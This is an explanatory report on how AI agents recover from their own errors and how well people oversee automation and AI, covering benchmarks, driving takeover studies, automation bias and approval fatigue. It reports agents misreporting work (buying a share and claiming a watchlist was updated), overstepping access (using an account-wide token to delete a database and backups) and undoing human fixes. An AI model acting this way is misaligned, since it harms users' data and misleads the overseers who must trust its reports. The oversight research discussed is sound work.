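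To recover fully, an agent must correct its mistake and finish the task without damaging anything it should have left alone. If it is serving a customer, it must also admit the error, follow the company's rules and make no false claims. An agent that gets a customer's phone working but leaves them paying for roaming it mistakenly turned on for another line does not meet this standard.

Agents cannot fully undo some errors. In one case, a user asked an agent to add a company's shares to a watchlist. The agent had no tool for that, so it placed an order to buy one share and told the user it had updated the watchlist. The trading system can cancel an order but cannot erase it, so the agent cannot restore the original records. Requiring it to do so is a strict test, since most customers would accept a cancellation, but the same problem would matter more with a completed purchase or a sent email.

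Before testing any model, the researchers showed that 57 of the 129 errors had a fix and proved that 15 had none. They could not determine whether the other 57 had one. They also traced 30 errors step by step and found that the wrong action itself made nine of them irreversible. Better recovery would not help with those nine, which could only be prevented.

Agents often failed to recover even from fixable errors. With guidance, GPT-6.1 Sol fully recovered from 54% of the 37 it attempted, and 12 of the 57 errors were never corrected by any model. When the researchers corrected an error themselves before handing over to the agents, the agents undid the correction in 20 of 180 runs.

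These figures may soon be out of date. A version of GPT-5.5 from April 2026 had three attempts at each of 18 fixable phone-company errors and never fully recovered without help. GPT-6.1 Sol fully recovered in 20 of the 54 runs without help, and in 44 with guidance. Both models ran at low reasoning effort, so they may be capable of more. The improvement was smaller on the scripted tasks, where unaided recoveries rose from two to nine out of 57.

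### Errors that surface late

The models in SecondChance took over immediately after an error, but in longer tasks an agent may build on a mistake for some time. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse, keyboard and typed commands. They linked short tasks into long ones, so that each task started from the result of the previous one, and recorded the correct value at every stage. They could then trace a failure back to the first uncorrected action that caused it.

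Most of these actions were bad decisions, such as using a record from the wrong year or creating events in the wrong calendar, and relatively few were misplaced clicks. Of the errors the team annotated, 78% became evident three or more steps later, with a median delay of 17 steps. Among the errors that became evident at all, 60% did so only at the last step.

The team then returned six agents (GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi-K3 and three smaller open models) to their own failed attempts, at points from zero to 25 steps after the mistake, which produced 2,250 starting states. The agents received the history of their earlier work but no warning. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of explicitly recognising a problem, 44.0%, when it resumed five steps after the mistake. GPT 5.5 had the highest completion rate, finishing 25.5% of tasks in at least one of three runs when it resumed 20 steps after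 the mistake. Claude Opus 4.8's completion rate never exceeded 7.7%.

Recognising the error made surprisingly little difference. Averaged across the six agents, 15.6% of runs in which the agent recognised the error succeeded, compared with 12.2% of those in which it did not. Agents often identified a problem but then left the damaged data alone or repaired only some of the consequences.

An error's origin also becomes harder to find as its effects spread and become easier to see. These agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots. Between 20 and 25 steps after the mistake, when the original screenshot dropped out of view, GPT 5.5's recognition rate rose from 16.2% to 21.0% while its completion rate fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. The operators of the chemical plant would have the same problem if they discovered spoiled product a year after the sensor began to drift.

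Training can improve recovery. Hu and colleagues gave an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, hints about past errors until it or a stronger model found a way to finish the task. They then removed the hints and trained the model on 8,577 such recoveries. Afterward, it recognized its own failures 35.2% of the time on average, up from 19.9%. Training on a similar quantity of ordinary successful work raised that rate only to 23.6%, so the gain came mostly from seeing mistakes repaired. The model trained on recoveries also completed 24.5% of one set of tasks that contained no earlier error, up from 9.2%. But it still rarely recovered fully, completing at most 4.7% of the tasks it had previously failed, and none when it resumed 20 or more steps after the mistake.

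### A deleted database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he describes how Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, deleted the live database behind his course website. Nolan (2026) reported the case in March in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*.

Grigorev used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a file listing the ones it controls. Against Claude Code's advice, he was adding a second website to the same project, and he had switched off Claude Code's requests for permission. He had also changed laptops and left the file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated everything as missing, and Claude Code began to create about a hundred resources instead of the five or six he expected.

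Grigorev noticed and stopped it. He told the agent to delete only the new items, leave the live system alone and show him a list first. Meanwhile, he copied the original file across, and the agent unpacked it into its working folder, so Terraform's list now described the live system. The agent suggested deleting everything on the list with one command. Grigorev agreed because he didn't know the list had changed. He discovered the loss when the website stopped loading.

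The first stage of recovery, noticing the error, succeeded only because Grigorev was watching. The repair failed because he and the agent had an outdated idea of what the list contained. Amazon's slow Enactor made much the same mistake when it relied on an earlier check. Neither the instruction to leave the live system alone nor Grigorev's approval of the command prevented the deletion.

Rollback nearly failed as well, because deleting the database also deleted the nightly backups that Grigorev had counted on. Amazon had kept a hidden copy, which took 24 hours to restore to his account after he paid for a higher level of support. He does not blame the agent and says the process should never have let it reach the live database. He now stores a separate backup every night.

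A similar case followed on 24 April. According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Railway, the company's cloud provider, later recovered the data. Abdelwahab's article for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the deletion as part of an attempt to fix an unrelated problem. The agent had found a password-like token with access to the whole account and used it to send a command that took effect at once. Had the deletion been made through Railway's website, it could have been undone within 48 hours, and Railway has since extended that delay to commands like the agent's.

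### How far do selected errors generalise?

Two anecdotes cannot show how often agents destroy data, and Dokme and colleagues point out that their collection of tests does not measure how often agents make errors, which matters a great deal in everyday use. If an agent makes a silent error in one task out of 50 and fully recovers from 16% of those errors, about 17 tasks in every 1,000 still go wrong, compared with 168 if it makes an error in one task out of five.

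Like the studies of outages, the desktop test draws only on failures, each traced to an action that the agent never undid. The 25.5% figure therefore measures how often the agent succeeded on a second try at errors it had already failed to fix, and its recovery rate across all its mistakes could be much higher. SecondChance has a different bias, since GPT-6.1 Sol had to repair errors that weaker models had made and that it might not have made itself.

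GPT-6.1 Sol completed every recoverable case in one test and 16% of cases in another, but the tests differed in their tasks, help and scoring, so the gap may not be due only to whether errors were announced or silent. UndoBench offers a cleaner comparison because it changed only the timing of the fault, though its agents always received some sign of trouble.

The newest models in these four tests were GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and of the two, only GPT-6.1 Sol faced silent errors. Developers have since released stronger models that none of the four tests covers. GPT-6.1 Sol improved so much on GPT-5.5 that the exact percentages are a poor guide to what the latest agents can do. The difference between fixing an error and passing a task's final check is likely to matter for longer, because an agent that leaves a duplicate payment behind can still appear to have succeeded.

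## What happens when a person must suddenly take over?

Alexey Grigorev was watching his programming agent closely but still approved the command that deleted his database. People who must step in when most automated systems fail have a harder job, because they may spend months watching a machine work properly and then have only minutes or seconds to handle a problem it can't.

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this arrangement tends to go wrong. Its central irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on the person supervising it. The paper deals mainly with industrial plants, but about 1,800 scholarly works had cited it by late 2016, according to Barry Strauch's 2017 tribute to Bainbridge. Later experiments support much of her argument, though researchers have tested some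 steps far more thoroughly than others.

### The work that designers leave behind

Bainbridge describes a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designer could not think how to automate, often with little support for doing them. Amazon's engineers were in this position in October 2025, when they had to restore a collapsed server-management system without an established procedure.

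The operator usually has to monitor the automation and, if it goes wrong, either take control or call someone more experienced. Monitoring sounds easy, but the owners installed the computer because it does the job better than a person. If it weighs more variables at greater speed, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which is little help when a wrong result looks normal. (People also tend to defer to a machine's suggestions, a separate problem known as automation bias.)

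Written procedures only partly help an operator who must suddenly take over, because the people who write them cannot foresee every failure. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions do not cover a failure.

This step of the argument follows from what designers can specify in advance, so it needs little testing. It applies less to systems with a second automated fallback, such as Level 4 cars.

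### Fading skill and missing knowledge

When experienced operators move a process from one steady level to another, they make few adjustments and the output settles quickly. Novices correct too much, and the output swings above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that physical skills decline without practice, especially the sense of how far and when to move a control. An expert who has only monitored the process for years may therefore perform like a novice.

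Suppose the operator at the chemical plant takes manual control of the cooling valve, and the mixture takes a minute to respond. Out of practice, the operator opens the valve too far, sees the temperature drop below the target a minute later, and then closes it too far. A practised operator would know roughly how far to turn it without waiting for the reading. The temperature swings also make diagnosis harder, because they could come from the fault or from the operator's corrections. Bainbridge concluded that someone taking over needs more skill than usual and fewer other things to do, because a process that has gone wrong often calls for unusual actions.

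Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom theory could replace the experience of controlling a plant. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never develop those skills.

Her evidence here is weaker than her reasoning. The studies of control skill she cites compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, so they show how much skill helps but don't measure how quickly an expert loses it.

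Operators sometimes lack the knowledge they need to take over because nobody gave it to them. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, discuss the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software meant to smooth out differences between the MAX and earlier 737s forced the aircraft into a dive. Boeing insisted that pilots moving from the older models needed no further training, and neither the pilots nor their airlines knew the software existed. Even with more practice at flying by hand, the pilots would not have known what was pushing the nose down.

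Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She used the case to show how much skill matters to people, and described monitoring without it as "very boring but very responsible". Switching to manual would also have kept the operators in practice at running the process themselves.

### Watching for failures that rarely come

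Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention while waiting for something that seldom happens. Bainbridge concluded from earlier experiments that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little changes. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, but someone must then notice if the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to log readings doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

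*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people catch failures that an automatic monitor misses. In four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulation, forty people steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. For some, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, and for others its reliability alternated every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing what it had missed. The researchers called this complacency, meaning too little checking of a machine that seems dependable.

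However, when people only had to watch the same display for malfunctions, they detected them very efficiently, no matter how reliable the routine was. This complicates Bainbridge's account, because the main problem in these sessions seems to have been that other tasks competed for people's attention. Boredom could still matter more on a long night shift, and the sessions were far too short to show what happens when nothing goes wrong for months.

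Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, report that experts as well as beginners become complacent, and conclude that simple practice cannot overcome this. Controlling a system directly seems to help. Strauch describes an earlier study by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automated one. One likely reason is that someone who moves a control expects a particular response and notices when it doesn't come.

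### Losing track of events

Bainbridge describes an operator running a process as keeping in mind a working picture made up of predictions and decisions about what the process will do next, rather than just a list of readings. This picture takes time to build, so operators at manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the process was behaving. A supervisor who has to act at once has only minimal information to go on.

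Researchers now call this picture situation awareness and divide it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. The UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* applies these levels to drivers of automated cars. At the chemical plant, they would mean noticing the spoiled product, realising that the sensor is wrong, and foreseeing the second reaction.

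In a 1995 experiment, people did a navigation task using an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored rules. After the program failed, those with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions. People who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. The most likely cause of the loss was that automation had turned people from active problem-solvers into passive recipients of information.

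If this is right, more automation should help when the automation works and hurt when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the highest trees fall hardest (*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, 2020). They rely largely on an earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more within one stage of a task, such as analysing information, or if it also handled a later stage, such as choosing an action.

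The experiments measured very different outcomes, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and then averaged the correlations across experiments. A correlation of +1 would mean that an outcome always rose with more automation, and −1 that it always fell.

| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
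| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Automation improved routine performance fairly consistently, but its drawbacks varied more. In five of the nine experiments on breakdowns, people performed worse with more automation, while in two of the 11 on situation awareness, their awareness improved. The reduction in workload narrowly missed statistical significance.

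The trade-off looked much steeper when automation recommended or chose actions rather than only analysing information. In comparisons across that boundary, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. People may keep a more up-to-date mental picture of the situation when they choose their own actions than when they approve a machine's choices. But only two of the six experiments in this comparison measured performance after a breakdown, so the figure is uncertain. Most of the 18 experiments also used students, who lacked years of professional experience.

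### A test with nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested these predictions on licensed operators. Crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. Their situation awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning warned designers against extending results from simple laboratory tasks to complex workplaces. In an earlier exchange, they had questioned whether the ranking method in the meta-analysis could support its conclusions.

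Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed, but the automation, a computer system that helped crews through their procedures, kept working. A working system could easily help people deal with a broken valve, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns automation that breaks down or gives bad advice.

They also objected that the awareness test asked operators which readings were important, but not what the current values were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They noted that the operators' own ratings suggested more automation left them further out of the loop, which fits the lumberjack effect. They added that, with eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference in how crews handled failures. It also did not measure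 routine performance, so it could not compare that with performance during failures.

The objection about the valve is the strongest. It means the nuclear experiment provides little evidence about failing automation, but the result is still useful because many emergencies begin with broken equipment while the automation works. Bainbridge cites an older study of pilots that is consistent with this result. With the autopilot on, the pilots reported planning in more depth when something was wrong with the aircraft, perhaps because they no longer had to fly it by hand, but in less depth when the difficulty came from conditions outside the aircraft. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled how far the lumberjack effect applies to complex workplaces.

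### How quickly drivers take the wheel

Driving provides far more data on takeovers, because a Level 3 car may require someone who has not been driving to take over at short notice. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from an alert, or a visible hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to take control. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

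Zhang and colleagues then compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which makes it easier to identify what caused a difference.

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with being alert | +1.19 seconds |
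| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds |
| Looking at something that needs no hands | +0.29 seconds |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 second |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a purely visual alert | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and types of alert each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of traffic is particularly uncertain, because *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that higher traffic volumes shortened takeover time. Both effects are plausible, since a busy road gives drivers more to check before they act but also more reason to hurry.

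Drivers may take over slowly even when they could act sooner. Participants who had to brake for a bright red stop sign responded in 0.87 seconds on average. Others, given a 60-second countdown, took about 20 seconds, presumably because they saw no need to rush. An average across such studies therefore reflects both how quickly drivers can respond and how quickly they choose to.

Averages also hide the slowest drivers. Suppose nine people take over in two seconds and the tenth needs nine seconds. The average is 2.7 seconds, so a car that allows five seconds appears to leave a generous margin, but one driver in ten would run out of time. Real takeover times are skewed in this way, as Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) report in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, acknowledge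 that their own meta-analysis has this problem, since collisions come from the outliers. They also acknowledge that it measured how fast people took over but not how well they then drove.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculate an average response time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Other researchers have found that drivers respond faster on the road than in simulators, and faster still after several rides. The manufacturers' drivers and situations may also have differed from those in the laboratory, so being on a real road may not fully explain why their response times were shorter.

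### Why understanding takes longer than steering

Liang and colleagues cite evidence that the time drivers need to get physically ready, such as by taking hold of the wheel, changes little from one situation to another, probably because the movement is largely a reflex. They therefore measure the time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually identify as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

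A driver who has been reading needs several separate looks to understand the road. The driver must find the lane, check the mirrors and the speed, and watch other vehicles long enough to judge where they are going, and the eyes can do only one of these things at a time. The driver must also look again to find out where the lorry behind is, because its position changes, unlike that of the steering wheel.

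UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, from the accident research institute of Germany's insurers, measured the difference. Sixty people aged 20 to 76 used a driving simulator. After a highly distracting drive, 90% of them had reached each of these points within the following times:

| Action | Time after the takeover request |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
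| Automation switched off | 7–8 seconds |
| First glances at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 seconds |

The times in the last two rows are four to eight seconds apart. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 130 to 270 metres in that gap, while the driver is in control but may not know what is behind the car. The times in both rows are much longer than Zhang and colleagues' average of 2.72 seconds, partly because they show when nine in ten drivers had reached each stage.

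A glance is only a rough sign of understanding, since people can look at a mirror without taking in what it shows. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research in which visually distracted drivers needed about seven seconds to regain situation awareness. In another simulator experiment, 50 people played a game on a tablet until the car asked them to drive. Those given four seconds' notice looked at 29% of the places where a hazard might emerge, compared with 47% for those given six seconds.

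Drivers can manage the first few seconds of a takeover well and still need more time to readjust. In one set of experiments, every driver responded to the takeover request and to the possible hazards that followed, but for up to 15 seconds they spent less time looking at the road ahead than in ordinary driving.

Many experiments give drivers seven seconds' warning before the car reaches its limit. Liang and colleagues report evidence that this may be too short, and the studies they compare recommend between five and 15 seconds. On average, those recommendations allow about 2.7 seconds for the takeover and another six for the driver to stabilise the car and deal with the situation. If the warning comes much earlier, a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat it as a false alarm. Drivers given more time may also use more of it to finish what they were doing.

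### Failures that give no warning

In almost all of this research, the driver is alerted to the failure. Of Zhang and colleagues' 520 average times, 486 come from conditions with a takeover request, and the other 34 start from an event that the driver could see or otherwise detect. These times measure how fast people respond once there is something to respond to, so they exclude the time before anyone notices a silent error, which might be months.

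Finally, Bainbridge argues that automatic control can hide a developing fault until the fault can no longer be controlled. This happened with the drifting sensor. It could also happen in a car with a slowly leaking front tyre. The steering system steers slightly against the pull to keep the car in its lane, so the passengers feel nothing. When the system reaches the limit of its correction, it hands control to a driver who does not know why the car is pulling to one side.

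Bainbridge thought that automatic systems monitored by a person should fail obviously, although engineers often admire systems whose performance declines gradually under stress. A gradual decline gives the person more time to respond in principle, but there is no clear point at which to take over.

At the chemical plant, the operator might first notice trouble when the pressure rises while the temperature reads 80. One of the two instruments must be misleading, and the temperature reading has looked perfect for a year. The operator has rarely turned the valve by hand, has never seen the second reaction, and has been watching other equipment too. It would be reasonable to check the pressure gauge first, but doing so would use up the time left to cool the mixture.

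How much this matters depends on the speed of the process. Bainbridge argued that if a failure can become serious within seconds, the process needs a reliable automatic response. If nobody can build one and the consequences would be unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the process. A person with several minutes to spare can stop and think. The plant's operator can also fall back on a safe state, whichever instrument is wrong, but a pilot with conflicting instruments has to keep flying while working out which one to believe.

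## Can people catch a machine's errors by reviewing its work?

The chemical plant's operator had too little time to find out which instrument was wrong. Many people who oversee automation have more time. A radiologist can study a scan before accepting a program's reading of it, a judge can set aside a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and a programmer can read an agent's code the next morning. Several laws rely on people like these to catch a machine's errors.

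Giving reviewers extra time helps less than one might expect. They have often seen the machine's answer before they start thinking about the problem, and most of the answers they see are right.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or to overlook a problem the machine fails to flag, despite evidence that the machine is wrong. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission. A radiologist makes an error of omission by passing a scan as clear when it shows a tumour that the program did not mark. Ordering a biopsy because the program marked a harmless shadow, although last year's scan shows the same shadow, is an error of commission.

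Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, following a target with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges and map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

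According to Aviation Today (2000), students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, even though their instruments showed otherwise.

In Skitka's report to NASA on this research, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, students who had the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those without it, because it helped them with the 88 events it handled properly. Removing the aid would have prevented some errors but caused more. Removing it might still be worthwhile in a real cockpit, where missing an engine fire matters far more than missing a few routine position reports.

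Professional pilots made errors of commission too. Aviation Today reports that in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, nearly all shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose one.

In a follow-up experiment, Skitka's team found that having students work in pairs rather than alone made no measurable difference to either kind of error. Neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or telling students that they must check. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 out of six to 2.6, but did not reduce errors of omission. This may be because people make errors of omission when the machine gives no alert, so they have no instruction to check.

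Later research has found the same problem in work with modern AI. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies of it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists mammograms with suggestions from a decision-support system. Wrong suggestions made the radiologists significantly less accurate, whatever their level of experience.

Evidence from public administration is more mixed. Reviewers there do not always defer to the machine, but they have difficulty telling when they should. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes police in London who used live facial recognition and judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States, by contrast, have often overridden a program's recommendation to release a defendant before trial.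 They were also harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. But child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening program's errors.

### Why review gets harder as machines improve

Signal detection theory describes how people pick out something rare from a background that resembles it. Gaube and colleagues apply it to oversight. In their account, reviewers look for cues that something is wrong and intervene once they have seen enough. They will intervene on some good outputs because they look suspicious and miss some bad ones because they look fine.

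Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 outputs, catches 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 5% of the good ones. The results depend heavily on how often the machine is wrong:

| Outputs that are wrong | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good outputs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 200 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 2 | About 500 | 1.6% |

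The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. The flags become less trustworthy only because the machine produces fewer errors to find and more good outputs to flag by mistake.

If each flag leads to a second check, the main drawback is the time this takes. Staff make about seven of these checks for every error they find when 1% of outputs are wrong, and about 63 when 0.1% are. If reviewers instead replace whatever looks wrong, they can add more errors than they remove. At a 1% error rate, they correct at most 80 outputs, so review makes things worse if they spoil more than 80 of the 495 good outputs they replace, or about one in six. At 0.1%, the threshold falls to eight of about 500.

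The reviewer could choose to flag an output only when the evidence against it is very strong, but would then miss more errors. In the standard version of the theory, the reviewer's suspicion follows a bell curve for good outputs and another, centered at a higher level, for bad outputs. If 1% of outputs contain errors, a reviewer cautious enough for half the flags to be right would catch only about 45% of the errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, the reviewer would have to be more cautious to meet the same standard and would catch about 12% of the errors, or roughly one for every ten thousand outputs reviewed.

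These figures assume that the reviewer stays equally alert, which is unlikely if they almost never find an error. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that a reviewer can rationally turn to other work when a system is very reliable. Someone who checks 100 outputs a day at a 0.1% error rate encounters an error about once every two working weeks, so an inattentive reviewer could go unnoticed for months.

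None of this is a reason to prefer a worse machine. Without review, the machine with a 0.1% error rate makes ten errors in 10,000 outputs, while the one with a 1% error rate still leaves 20 after review. But as the machine improves, the same reviewing effort prevents fewer errors.

### People and AI compared with either alone

Reviewers might still be worth having if people and machines usually corrected each other's mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations, so that different tasks can be compared on one scale.

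People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 on average. However, they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23, and this gap depended on the task and on who was stronger:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People were better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
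| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |

One team ran several tasks with the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its every suggestion. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

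This is a problem for reviewers, because organisations often adopt AI for tasks it does better than their staff. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is also how many institutions arrange human oversight.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the pattern has persisted with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse, by 0.35, than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI.

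Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though this could reflect other features of those experiments. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations. In the newer analysis, AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the details are less certain than the overall pattern.

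Average performance is also an imperfect measure of oversight. A doctor who overrules a good program too often might lower the average score but prevent a mistake that would have killed a patient. An organisation also needs to know whether the person or the program performs better before it can choose the better one, and finding out usually takes a trial of both.

### Approval fatigue

Programmers who use coding agents may have to review an agent's actions many times in one session. Anthropic designed Claude Code to ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some people turn the requests off, as Alexey Grigorev had done before his agent deleted his database.

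Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August. This rate alone doesn't show how well they catch errors, because most requests probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. If 99% of requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them.

A better test is to show people commands that are known to be dangerous. The developer site Hyrax reports that when Anthropic did this, its testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline over a session.

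These results suggest that the assumed 80% catch rate was far too high. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors would miss about 86 of the 100 errors in the 1% example. The drop from 17% to 5% fits well with fatigue, but the rate was low from the start, so rest breaks alone would not solve the problem.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It used them to justify making "auto mode" the default on several of its plans, which replaces most requests for permission with automated checks. It also says that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more proposed code changes. Testers may be less careful than people whose own files are at risk. A classifier's false alarms also matter, as a reviewer's do, so its value depends on how many harmless commands it blocks as well as how many dangerous ones.

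Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Hyrax infers that programmers read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. That is plausible, but users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want, not because they have caught an error. Even so, the contrast is a reason to ask people fewer, larger questions.

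### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that approving an agent's work over hours and months weakens the attention, judgement and knowledge that the job requires.

Their argument begins with the reviewer's workload. The user of an agent must pursue a goal while also checking each step the agent takes towards it. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so users rely on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for instance, assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also do less of the work themselves, so their skills fade, much as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

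Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers may treat users' approval as a sign that an agent did well and use it in training. If tired people approve reports that sound confident and are easy to skim, training will favour agents that write them. Users will then check the work even less carefully, and their approval will become an even worse guide to its quality.

This position paper by Mitchell and colleagues contains no new measurements, but the studies they cite support parts of their argument. Researchers have found that people rely too much on AI, that they prefer flattering models, and that programmers using agents become less familiar with the code they must review. One early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay with AI is different from overseeing AI, and measuring the brain during a task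 does not show a lasting loss of ability. Anthropic's test showed a decline within a session, which might disappear after a night's sleep.

The central claim is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. To test it, researchers would need to follow overseers for months, compare them with similar people who do the same work without agents, and measure how well both groups catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as potential. To establish it, researchers would need evidence that an agent's reports changed because its reviewers were tired.

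Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. Neither reply shows that people cannot learn to oversee agents well, but a company would be unwise to rely on people adapting without checking whether they have.

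One proposed check is for an employer to plant known errors, or "canaries", in an agent's work and count how many the reviewer catches. This would reveal an inattentive reviewer much sooner than waiting for rare real errors. It is also a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results to judge staff instead of improving oversight.

### Laws that require a human

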